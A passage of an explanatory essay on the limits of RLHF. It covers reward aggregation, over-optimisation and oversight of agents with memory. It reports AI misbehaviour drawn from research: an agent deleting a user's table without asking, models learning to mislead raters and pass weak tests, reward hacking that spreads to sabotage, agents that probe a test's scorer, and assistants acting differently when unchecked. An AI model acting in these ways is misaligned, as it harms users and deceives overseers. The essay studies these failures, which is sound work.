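This can happen without an attacker or a false memory. Suppose an assistant that manages databases remembers 50 jobs. In 20 of them it didn't ask the user for confirmation, and those jobs finished sooner and earned better ratings. On job 51, it doesn't ask, and it deletes a table the user needed. Every entry in its record was true, but the record contained no case in which asking would have prevented a loss like this.

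The agents that stopped querying the database before submitting show a milder form of this problem. The best history version kept only successful attempts, so it had no record of skipped checks leading to failure. GRPO partly corrected the habit, but only because the tests penalised wrong answers. If the score had rewarded speed alone, the same training could have strengthened the habit.

### Oversight after release

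An agent's behaviour can drift in these ways while its weights remain identical to the ones its developer tested, so an auditor who compares the weights with the approved copy will find no change. Researchers who analyse the network's internal workings might find the problem, but only if they run the network on the agent's accumulated memory.

Testing behaviour at release leaves a similar gap, because the tests measure what the agent does with an empty memory or with context the testers supply. After months of use, the agent may act on thousands of records that no tester has seen. Good behaviour learned through RLHF has to carry over to those records, which didn't exist during training.

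Reading the agent's memory may not reveal the danger either. Agrawal and colleagues ran their method in reverse to find instructions that lowered a model's score while still describing the task correctly. The instructions it found included trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. They reduced the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on AIME 2025 from 76 to 10 per cent, mainly because the model ended most of its responses with a placeholder from the instructions instead of an answer. Someone checking these instructions for harmful content would probably have approved them.

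Testing a copy of the agent with its memory included would be more informative. An operator could run the same safety tests every week and restore an earlier memory if the results got worse. If 10,000 users each had their own agent and memory, testing every copy would be expensive, so the operator might focus on agents that can spend money or delete data.

Restoring an old memory isn't enough to undo an agent's adaptation if its weights have changed as well. Mirtaheri and colleagues took agents that had adapted in both ways and ran them with only their new weights or only their memory. On xarray bugs it had already practised on, one agent solved 43.8 per cent with both, 32.1 per cent with only its new weights and 23.6 per cent with only its memory. On the app tasks, the new weights without the memory did worse than the original model. Deleting such an agent's memory leaves weights that were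 trained to work with it, rather than the version that the developer released. That combination of new weights and no memory may never have been tested.

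## How RLHF turns many judgements into one reward

In most of the experiments so far, a test program or a game determined whether the agent had succeeded. RLHF instead learns its reward from people, who often disagree about which answer is better. The reward model still gives each answer one score, so fitting it to their choices amounts to a vote.

### How 60 per cent becomes 98 per cent

Suppose raters compare a frank reply (A) and a gentle reply (B) to a beginner who wants feedback on a short story. Sixty per cent prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B.

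Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal rewards give a 50 per cent probability, and a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent. Training sets the rewards to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Here that means σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.6, so the gap is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

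The next step trains the policy π to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the starting model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The odds of choosing A over B are therefore the starting odds times 1.5^(1/β).

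If β is 0.1 and the starting model was equally likely to write either reply, the odds in favour of the frank reply become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model writes it about 98 per cent of the time.

The reward model recorded the 60–40 split accurately, but the policy step exaggerated it. With β at 1, the best policy would choose A 60 per cent of the time, as the raters did. With β at 0.1, it would choose A 60 per cent of the time even if only 51 per cent of raters preferred A. Real training may stop before it reaches the best policy, but it pushes the model in that direction.

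### What the score leaves out

The 40 per cent who preferred the gentle reply now almost never get it. We also can't tell from the reward gap whether they were a distinct group. The gap would be 0.405 if 100 people each picked A 60 per cent of the time, or if 60 people always picked A and 40 always picked B. In the first case, the raters may be making noisy guesses about a shared standard, and following the majority reduces the noise. In the second, following the majority overrules 40 people who consistently prefer B.

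The comparisons also leave out the raters' reasons. Some raters may have chosen A for its honesty and others for its brevity, so which feature the reward model learns to reward depends on other comparisons. A rater may also be unable to choose because two goals conflict. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that developers commonly discard such pairs, and propose letting raters label them "incomparable".

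Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users and very costly for the rest.

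Suppose 80 per cent of students each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, and the poorer 20 per cent each gain 50. Mentioning the grant then brings an average gain of 9.2 units. If the poorer students gained only 2 units each, mentioning it would bring an average loss of 0.4. The raters would make the same choices in both cases, 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant, so no algorithm that uses only comparisons can distinguish the two cases, however much data it has. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this as a general result.

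Asking people for numerical ratings would help only if they used the same scale and didn't exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's income. They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry reward ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

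Suppose there is a third reply, C, which is gentle but vague. The 60 per cent rank the replies A, B, C, and the 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (frank) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (gentle) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (vague) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Reply A beats each of the others by a majority, but reply B has the highest average. The fitted reward for B is about 0.31 above A's, so with β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the policy writes B about 95 per cent of the time. Without C in the comparisons, it would have written A 98 per cent of the time. The result therefore depends on which other replies the developer included, even when nobody's favourite changes.

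B isn't necessarily a bad choice, since every rater ranks it first or second. Borda count can protect a minority from a majority's narrow preference. But it also rewards lying. If the 60 per cent claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win. A group of raters that understood the system could steer the model this way.

The learned Borda count ranking usually matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because the students' views on the grant vary far more than their views on most other content.

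Hidden context can also come from the developer's instructions. For one dataset, the AI company Anthropic asked some raters to choose the more helpful of two answers and others to choose the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part of the data separately and on both together. They then tested how often each model preferred the harmful answer when the prompt was a "jailbreak", designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The model trained on helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer in 52.4 per cent of cases, the one trained on harmlessness data in 3.7 per cent, and the one trained on both in 25.1 per cent.

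They also trained a version that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed. When they judged answers by the low end of the range, the rate fell from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent, and the model identified helpful answers among the harmless ones just as accurately. The experiment tested only reward models, not chatbots trained on them, but it shows that ordinary comparisons contain some evidence of disagreement that a single score omits.

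### One reward for several groups

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove what they call an impossibility result, a lower bound on how much worse a group does, by its own reward, under the single-reward policy than under a policy made for that group alone. This bound increases as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters shrinks.

The theorem assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of limited size. It also assumes that the group differs from some other group more than any of the remaining groups do. With only two groups, any difference between them meets this second assumption.

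"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. If two groups want different replies to the same request, no policy that treats them alike can be ideal for both, however many rewards it learned from. So the theorem is partly about using one model for everybody.

Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. They trained one reward model on the groups' mixed choices and tested how often it predicted each group's choices correctly. The experiments show that a small imbalance between the groups can quickly hurt the minority.

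| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a ratio of 2 to 1, the model was already no better than chance for the minority. Real groups probably overlap more than these simulated ones, so the drop might be smaller in practice.

As a remedy, Chakraborty and colleagues learn a separate reward for each group. Their algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats. It then trains one policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. On one pair of simulated groups, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 57.5 per cent of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0 per cent by the second's.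 A model trained on a single reward from a 10-to-1 mixture of the groups scored 55.1 and 45.1 per cent. The test used only 50 prompts, so small differences are weak evidence.

In a smaller test, 80 per cent of the simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20 per cent preferred short ones. The single-reward model produced long, positive reviews, while the new method produced short, positive ones. The improvement is clear, but a review can easily be both short and positive, and it is harder for feedback to be both frank and gentle.

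If each group in the story example gets 1 for its preferred reply and 0 for the other, the worst-off group does best when the policy writes each reply half the time. This holds even if only 1 per cent of people want the gentle reply, because the rule ignores group size. The rule also needs the groups' rewards to be on a common scale. Comparisons determine only the gaps between rewards, so subtracting 1 from both of the second group's rewards fits its choices equally well. But that group would then always look worst off, and the policy would write the gentle reply almost every time. Someone has to choose each group's zero point, because the comparisons don't determine it.

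### When unanimous raters lose

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, tests voting rules against axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied two of them to reward learning:

- Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards follow that ranking.

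The rewards for the three replies to the short story violate the second axiom, because B gets the highest reward even though the majority ranking is A, B, C. Borda count does satisfy Pareto optimality, so if every rater prefers one answer to another, a reward model that can give any answer any score will score the preferred answer higher, at least when raters compare every pair equally often.

Ge and colleagues prove that both axioms can fail when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features. Their proof covers the Bradley-Terry model and a broad class of similar methods. A small example shows how such a model can get a unanimous preference wrong. It adapts a construction from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*.

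Suppose two-thirds of raters care only about how detailed an answer is, and one-third care only about how warm it is. They compare every pair of these four answers:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P+ | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| Q | 1.52 | −2.04 | 0.53 |
| R | 1.88 | −2.76 | 0.87 |

All the raters prefer P+ to P because P+ is slightly more detailed and slightly warmer. They split two to one on every other pair. The Bradley-Terry fit gives detail a weight of −0.89 and warmth −0.92, so it assigns P+ a lower reward than P.

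Nobody wanted less detail or less warmth, but Q and R are both detailed and cold, so the model can fit their popularity by rewarding coldness. The negative weights happen to reproduce the five split votes slightly better than sensible weights would. The unanimous vote can't correct this because P and P+ are almost identical, so ranking them in the wrong order barely worsens the model's fit.

The mistake is tiny for P+ but larger for new answers. An answer that scored 1 on both measures would get a reward of −1.81, well below P's, although every rater would prefer it to P.

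Pareto optimality can also fail with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of their weights. In each case, they fix the type of model first and then construct data that makes it fail. Their proofs don't show how often ordinary data causes such failures in reward models with billions of weights.

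Better data can help. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under some further assumptions, weighted-sum rewards regain Pareto optimality when the differences within the compared pairs are all the same size and spread evenly across every direction, though majority consistency can still fail. Changing the voting rule can also help. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates them less often than the Bradley-Terry model.

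### A trilemma without a proof

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse human values, resist manipulation and changing conditions, and be computationally feasible to train. They say in the abstract that they prove this, and that achieving the first two for the whole world would take a number of operations that grows exponentially with the complexity of the context.

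It is a position paper and contains no such proof. It states the trilemma informally and gives formulas for the computation required without deriving them. Its limitations section calls the arguments "complexity sketches" and acknowledges the lack of empirical validation. It cites the theorem in *MaxMin-RLHF* for the failure of a single reward, but that theorem does not address computation.

The definitions also don't match the claim. Sahoo and colleagues count a policy as representative if the system's estimate of its value is close to the average value people place on it. A policy that 40 per cent of people hate could pass this test perfectly. Estimating an average also doesn't require a sample that grows with the population. If people rated one policy from 0 to 1, about 18,000 randomly chosen raters would be enough to estimate the world's average to within 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence.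 Finding the best of many policies would take more data, but Sahoo and colleagues don't show that it would take exponentially more.

The trade-offs they describe may still be real. Recruiting raters from more countries costs money, and an open system is easier for organised groups to manipulate. But these practical difficulties don't prove that a solution is impossible.

### Somebody has to settle disagreements

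A defender of RLHF can reply that any system that has to act must settle disagreements somehow. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly argues that every method of learning from preferences implies a rule for collective decisions. Replacing Borda count with majority rule, or with a rule that favours the worst-off group, changes who wins, but somebody still loses when the system can give only one answer.

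This is a good defence of aggregating preferences, but a weaker defence of aggregating them unknowingly. A developer who chooses Borda count can explain the choice and watch for manipulation, but one who simply fits a reward model may not know that a vote took place, or that adding reply C changed the winner.

Unlike a government passing a law, a chatbot can also give different people different answers. It can ask the beginner whether they want frank feedback. It can mention in one sentence that the Pell Grant exists for students from low-income families, which takes richer students only a few seconds to read. Some raters disagree only because neither of the two answers they saw was good enough.

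### Rewards for each group or person

Developers can go further and train a separate reward model for each group, or even each user. People who like frank feedback and people who like gentle feedback would then both get the kind they prefer. The strength of their preferences would matter less, because nobody would have to outvote anyone else.

A separate reward for each user would depend on that one person's approval. If a user thinks their business plan is brilliant and prefers replies that agree, a personal reward will teach the assistant to agree. Under a shared reward, raters who see the plan's flaws might outvote that user. Personal rewards also leave out the judgements of everyone except the user, including people the reply could harm, such as the victim of a fraudulent email that the user may be delighted with.

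Personal rewards need common limits, such as rules against deception and helping people harm others. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) mentions that personalisation raises the question of which values are acceptable to build into a model. People disagree about that too, so the developer still needs a way to combine their judgements, though on fewer questions.

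### Matters of taste and matters of fact

Another option is to match the spread of opinion, so that the model writes the frank reply 60 per cent of the time and the gentle one 40 per cent. The minority's preferred reply then appears regularly, but if the model doesn't know who is asking, a random user gets the reply they prefer only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The policy that writes the frank reply 98 per cent of the time satisfies about 60 per cent of users, although almost all of them belong to the majority.

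Preserving the spread of judgements works better when people want variety. If someone asks for ten cat names, a model whose suggestions reflect many tastes is more useful than one that always suggests the most popular names.

Matching the split in raters' opinions works badly for facts. If 40 per cent of raters think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model shouldn't say so 40 per cent of the time. RLHF exaggerates the majority view, which helps here because it turns a 60 per cent majority for Canberra into a 98 per cent chance of the right answer. But if 60 per cent of raters had believed it was Sydney, the model would be wrong 98 per cent of the time. For factual questions, the developer needs evidence other than raters' opinions, such as an atlas.

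## The case against RLHF as the only alignment method

Even if every rater agreed about every answer, a model trained on their choices could still go wrong. The main reasons fit together as an argument with five premises:

1. A reward model only approximates what people want, and strong optimisation pulls the two apart.
2. Raters reward answers that convince them, even when the answers are wrong.
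3. Good behaviour in the situations used for training may not carry over to others.
4. The same record of rewards fits several different motives.
5. A reward that stays fixed stops matching values that change.

The conclusion is that developers can't rely on RLHF alone to align a model. Each premise describes a separate way RLHF can fail, so the conclusion doesn't depend on all five being true. RLHF could still be useful, or even necessary.

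### Too much optimisation against an imperfect reward

Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy reward so far that the true objective gets worse. Measuring it with human raters would take a huge number of expensive judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the raters and defined its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the larger model's score rose at first and then fell.

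In some of these experiments, the language model wrote n answers to each request and the small reward model picked the best. The true score then followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The constants α and β depend on the reward model: α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly further optimisation eats into it. The table shows the curve for α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values.

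| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | True score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after trying up to 1,000 answers per request, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but its formula has log d in place of the second d.

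The true score falls when the reward model's errors get worse far from its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors alone can't explain the fall. If they vary as much as the true score does, an answer that the reward model rates 2 points above average will have a true score about 1 point above average, so choosing higher-rated answers still leads to better ones.

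Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the true score. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that much the same curve fits these methods, and that correcting for answer length didn't remove the effect.

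More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the improvement in true reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. If pM is 500, the data can support a gain of at most 3.7σ. If it is 500,000, the limit is 5.3σ, so a thousand times more data raises the limit by only about 40 per cent. The proof assumes that knowing the true reward of one answer doesn't help predict the reward of another. Real reward models can generalise, for instance by learning that invented quotations are bad. But the predicted pattern also fitted experiments with real reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons,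 explaining 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

Developers often respond to over-optimisation by collecting new comparisons of the current model's answers and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that spreading the same amount of reinforcement learning over k rounds would add βd log k to the true score. They assumed that each new reward model would be as reliable as the last.

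Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that a language model influences the reward model that will later grade it, because the reward model retrains on the language model's answers. Standard algorithms ignore this influence. The language model then finds answers that the reward model overrates, and these come to dominate the next round of training data, which can reinforce the reward model's errors.

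The proposed remedy lowers an answer's score when the reward model overrates it, especially if retraining would change that score a lot. Nobody knows an answer's true value, so a practical version uses the change in its score at the latest retraining. If the score fell from 8 to 7, the method treats the answer as still overrated and lowers its score further.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a small, 1-billion-parameter language model. Excluding ties, another model rated the results above those of ordinary iterative RLHF in 63.2 per cent of comparisons when the method had access to the true preferences, and in 54.6 per cent when it didn't. They describe these tests as a proof of concept. In smaller simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, so the risk may be lower with large reward models.

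The evidence for over-optimisation is strong, but the true score rises before it falls. A developer who stops near the peak gets a better model than the original. Finding the peak requires a measure other than the reward model, such as new human judgements.

### Raters who can't check the answer

The simulated rater in Gao and colleagues' experiments was never wrong, but human raters can mistake a convincing answer for a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers a model gave before and after training. Thirty-five people had three minutes for each question about a long story, and ten students had ten minutes for each programming problem. For the story questions, the study used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general comparisons by users of the website Chatbot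 Arena.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the model's correctness. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers about stories, and its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests that people wrote for them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model got better at the tasks and misled people far less often.

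Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind these results. The reward model never received the story, so it could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the language model received a version cut to 482. Using GPT-4o, Chandna and colleagues estimated that 88.6 per cent of the shortened training stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to argue plausibly.

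They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story and used a newer language model, which they had reason before answering. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounted for most of the improvement.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because human judges in earlier research hadn't read the whole story either. But those judges had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations. The critique is also limited, since Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with people. They also found that the programming experiment had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if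 this explained most of the effect in that experiment.

The programming result may therefore be sounder, but its reward didn't come from human feedback. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, to imitate how people check code. The result shows that a model can learn to exploit weak tests in ways that also fool people.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions, a problem that became widely known in 2025 when OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o. But they question how much it happens in ordinary RLHF with paid raters.

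The premise is therefore most convincing when raters can't check an answer. A rater who has the full story can catch an invented quotation, but one who has ten minutes to judge a 10,000-line program is closer to the position of the reward model that never saw the story. Such cases will become more common as models take on harder work.

### Training on chats and acting elsewhere

Raters can also reward only the behaviour they see. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on 100,000 conversations, none of which lets it delete a database. The reward model has never scored a deletion, so if the assistant is later able to delete a database, its behaviour will depend on how it generalises from those conversations.

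In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including attempts at sabotage. RLHF with chat-style requests then made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to act on its own.

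Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The last, called inoculation prompting, seems to stop the model from linking the permitted cheating to a generally bad character.

The misbehaviour in this study began with flawed programming rewards, not with human feedback. RLHF failed only at correcting it afterwards, and a more varied version of RLHF worked better. This supports the premise about carrying behaviour over to new situations, but it also suggests that narrow training data was a large part of the problem. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) similarly concludes that safety training can reduce or increase harmful behaviour, depending on how developers design the training environment.

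Reward models can also generalise badly. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) investigates emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in many other situations. The researchers trained reward models and language models on the same 1,000 pairs of answers, then tested the reward models on pairs written for eight open-ended questions. The training affected the reward model far more strongly than any of the language models. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers measured a reward model by its scores and a language model by how likely it was to write each answer. A reward model that has generalised badly could pass the fault on to every model trained against it.

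Agents can also misbehave in tests meant to contain them. OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. The incident doesn't isolate RLHF as the cause, because it also involved the agents' other training, their instructions and weaknesses in the test environment, and there was no comparison group of similar agents trained without RLHF.

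Lessons from training often carry over to new situations. For example, the agent that Fallah and colleagues trained resisted attacks it hadn't practised on. But developers can't test every situation, so it is difficult for them to know in advance which lessons will transfer.

### One record of rewards and several motives

Suppose one assistant reports bugs because it wants the code to work, while another reports them because it wants to please raters who look for bugs. If the raters always check, both assistants report every bug and receive the same rewards. Someone who starts out thinking the first kind is nine times as likely as the second should still think so after a million such rewards, because both kinds would produce the same record. The two behave differently when they work overnight and nobody will check.

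In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward doesn't automatically become an agent's goal. During training, it strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Turner is objecting to a simple account of reinforcement learning in which an agent wants reward itself, so a capable agent would try to take control of whatever supplies it.

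In the REINFORCE rule, the reward only scales the change in the weights. The agent doesn't need to know its score or want it, and a language model in ordinary RLHF usually doesn't see the score. An assistant rewarded for reporting bugs might come to aim at reward, but it might instead aim at working code, at pleasing raters or at writing reports that look thorough.

This weakens confident predictions that RLHF will produce models that seize control of their reward. It also weakens the hope that a perfect reward would produce a model with the intended goal. Better raters would make the rewards more accurate, but two assistants with different goals that behaved identically in training would still earn identical rewards.

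In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) compares a calculator with a lookup table that contains the answer "2" for "1+1". Both give the same output, but only the calculator does arithmetic. He argues that an RLHF-trained system can likewise produce ethical answers by optimising for its reward model's score rather than by responding to moral reasons. This is possible, but he goes too far when he says that the system's genuine value is the score. If the system's answers fit several motives, they can't show which one it has.

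Other training methods share this problem. A model that imitates honest people might learn to be honest or only to sound honest. Similarly, an employer can't always tell a principled employee from a cautious one. Employers use surprise inspections, and developers can create situations where different motives lead to different actions. This works less well if the model can tell when it is being tested.

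Examining the network's internal activity might help, but Wen and colleagues' results are discouraging. They tested a type of detector that had almost perfectly recognised when a model deliberately trained to write flawed code was doing so. On their RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing. This may be because a model can learn to write convincing but faulty programs without representing them internally as faulty.

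### A reward that stays still while values change

The last premise concerns what happens after training. Spizzirri argues that no fixed representation of human values, whether a reward model, a utility function or a list of written principles, can keep a powerful system aligned. He combines three philosophical problems. Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Some values, such as liberty and equality, may have no common measure. And an AI system can change the world so much that the recorded values no longer mean what they did when people wrote them down.

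To take one of his examples, a developer might train an assistant to be transparent by rewarding clear explanations of its reasoning. Later the assistant becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. People now need to distinguish clear explanations from faithful ones, but the old comparisons don't capture that distinction because the people who made them didn't need it yet.

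Spizzirri thinks the known remedies undermine each other. Richer data on people's choices also contains more conflicts between their values. Keeping several objectives separate avoids forcing them onto one scale, but the objectives' meanings can change, and the system still has to choose between them when it acts. He doesn't claim to have proved that every fixed specification must fail.

The obvious reply is to retrain the reward model regularly. Spizzirri calls the result "a fresher dead snapshot", because the system still optimises a fixed target between updates. He adds that people express new preferences using old concepts. But they also invent new concepts when they need them, as he does when he separates two meanings of transparency. A developer could put that distinction in the raters' instructions, and the next reward model could learn it.

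With monthly retraining, the reward model is still about two weeks out of date on average. That delay hardly matters for an assistant that formats invoices, but it could matter a great deal for a system whose trades change the financial markets it operates in. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for limited tools that people monitor from outside, and he aims his conclusion at more autonomous systems.

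He also rejects the idea that a model could adapt through its context, because each session starts again from the same weights. His argument leaves out agents with lasting memory, although the weights still determine how such an agent uses what it remembers.

Spizzirri proposes a system whose values develop through continuing interaction, so that even its concepts can change. He leaves open whether anyone can build one. Such a system might keep up with human values, but it might also drift away from them, like the agents Shao and colleagues studied, which became less safe as they accumulated experience. A fixed standard gives an operator something to compare the system with, so removing it could make a bad change harder to notice.

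### How far the defence goes

RLHF has made language models much more useful. In OpenAI's 2022 tests of InstructGPT, raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on demonstrations and then with RLHF, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training optimises for the same preferences, so this result alone can't rule out that the model had learned to look good. But raters can easily check whether an answer follows the user's request, and GPT-3's answers often didn't. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, accuracy rose by 23 points when the models had the information they needed, which is evidence that doesn't depend on approval.

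Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has defended it as a baseline rather than a full solution. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he argued that researchers needed to get a simple method working before they could make progress on harder problems, such as supervising work that people can't easily evaluate. The view that RLHF isn't enough by itself is therefore consistent with his defense.

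RLHF can also include better evaluation. Raters can break a task into smaller pieces, let another model criticise an answer or have two models debate it. If raters working alone accepted 48 per cent of wrong programs, and a critic exposed the fault in half of those, the raters would accept only 24 per cent. The training algorithm could stay the same. However, Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors, and a critic that misses the same errors as the rater would add little.

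The second premise is a serious objection if RLHF means only quick comparisons by unaided people. It is weaker if RLHF includes any training on human judgement, however much help the evaluators have, because many of the failures in Wen and colleagues' experiments then look like faults in one version of the method. Assisted evaluation does less to address a model's motives or its behaviour in untested situations.

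Developers already combine RLHF with other training and safeguards, so few of them would argue that it is enough on its own. The practical disagreement is about how much they can safely rely on it.

### Which faults belong to RLHF?

The objections apply to different things, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Source of the fault | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | A rater accepts an invented quotation | More time, better information or help with checking |
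| Any proxy | A program passes two easy tests but fails on harder cases | Better measures, independent checks and less optimisation |
| Scalar reward | A score can't enforce a limit on average risk | Separate objectives and explicit limits |
| Training on limited examples | An assistant behaves well in chats but not when it controls tools | More varied training and tests |

Replacing raters with a test program would fix the first fault but not the second. Even if raters had more time, developers couldn't use a score to enforce a limit on average risk. If developers switched from RLHF to imitation, they would still have to guess how the model will behave in situations the examples don't cover.

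Four of the five premises would still apply if the reward were a vector. A model can over-optimise five imperfect scores just as it can one, and a rater who misses a bug will miss it even when asked for five scores. Only the last premise, about changing values, depends partly on the reward being a single number, because Spizzirri thinks some values can't be measured on the same scale. But a vector reward would also go out of date if nobody updated it.

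Separate scores could still make some failures easier to spot. If a model's style score keeps rising while its accuracy score stays flat, a developer may notice that it is learning to persuade, whereas a combined score would show only that the model was improving.

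## Adding to the single reward or replacing it

A developer who keeps separate scores for style and accuracy still has to decide how the model should learn from them. Researchers and companies have proposed at least five ways to go beyond a single learned reward: combining several rewards, writing down principles, rewarding real consequences, building a system whose parts restrain one another, and adding safeguards that don't depend on the reward. Each still requires someone to decide the trade-offs, but changes who that is.

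### Weights, limits and priorities

Suppose a developer has three versions of a coding assistant and knows how often each one completes a job and how often it deletes data without asking.

| Version | Jobs completed | Unapproved deletions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 3% |
| B | 80% | 0.5% |
| C | 70% | 0.1% |

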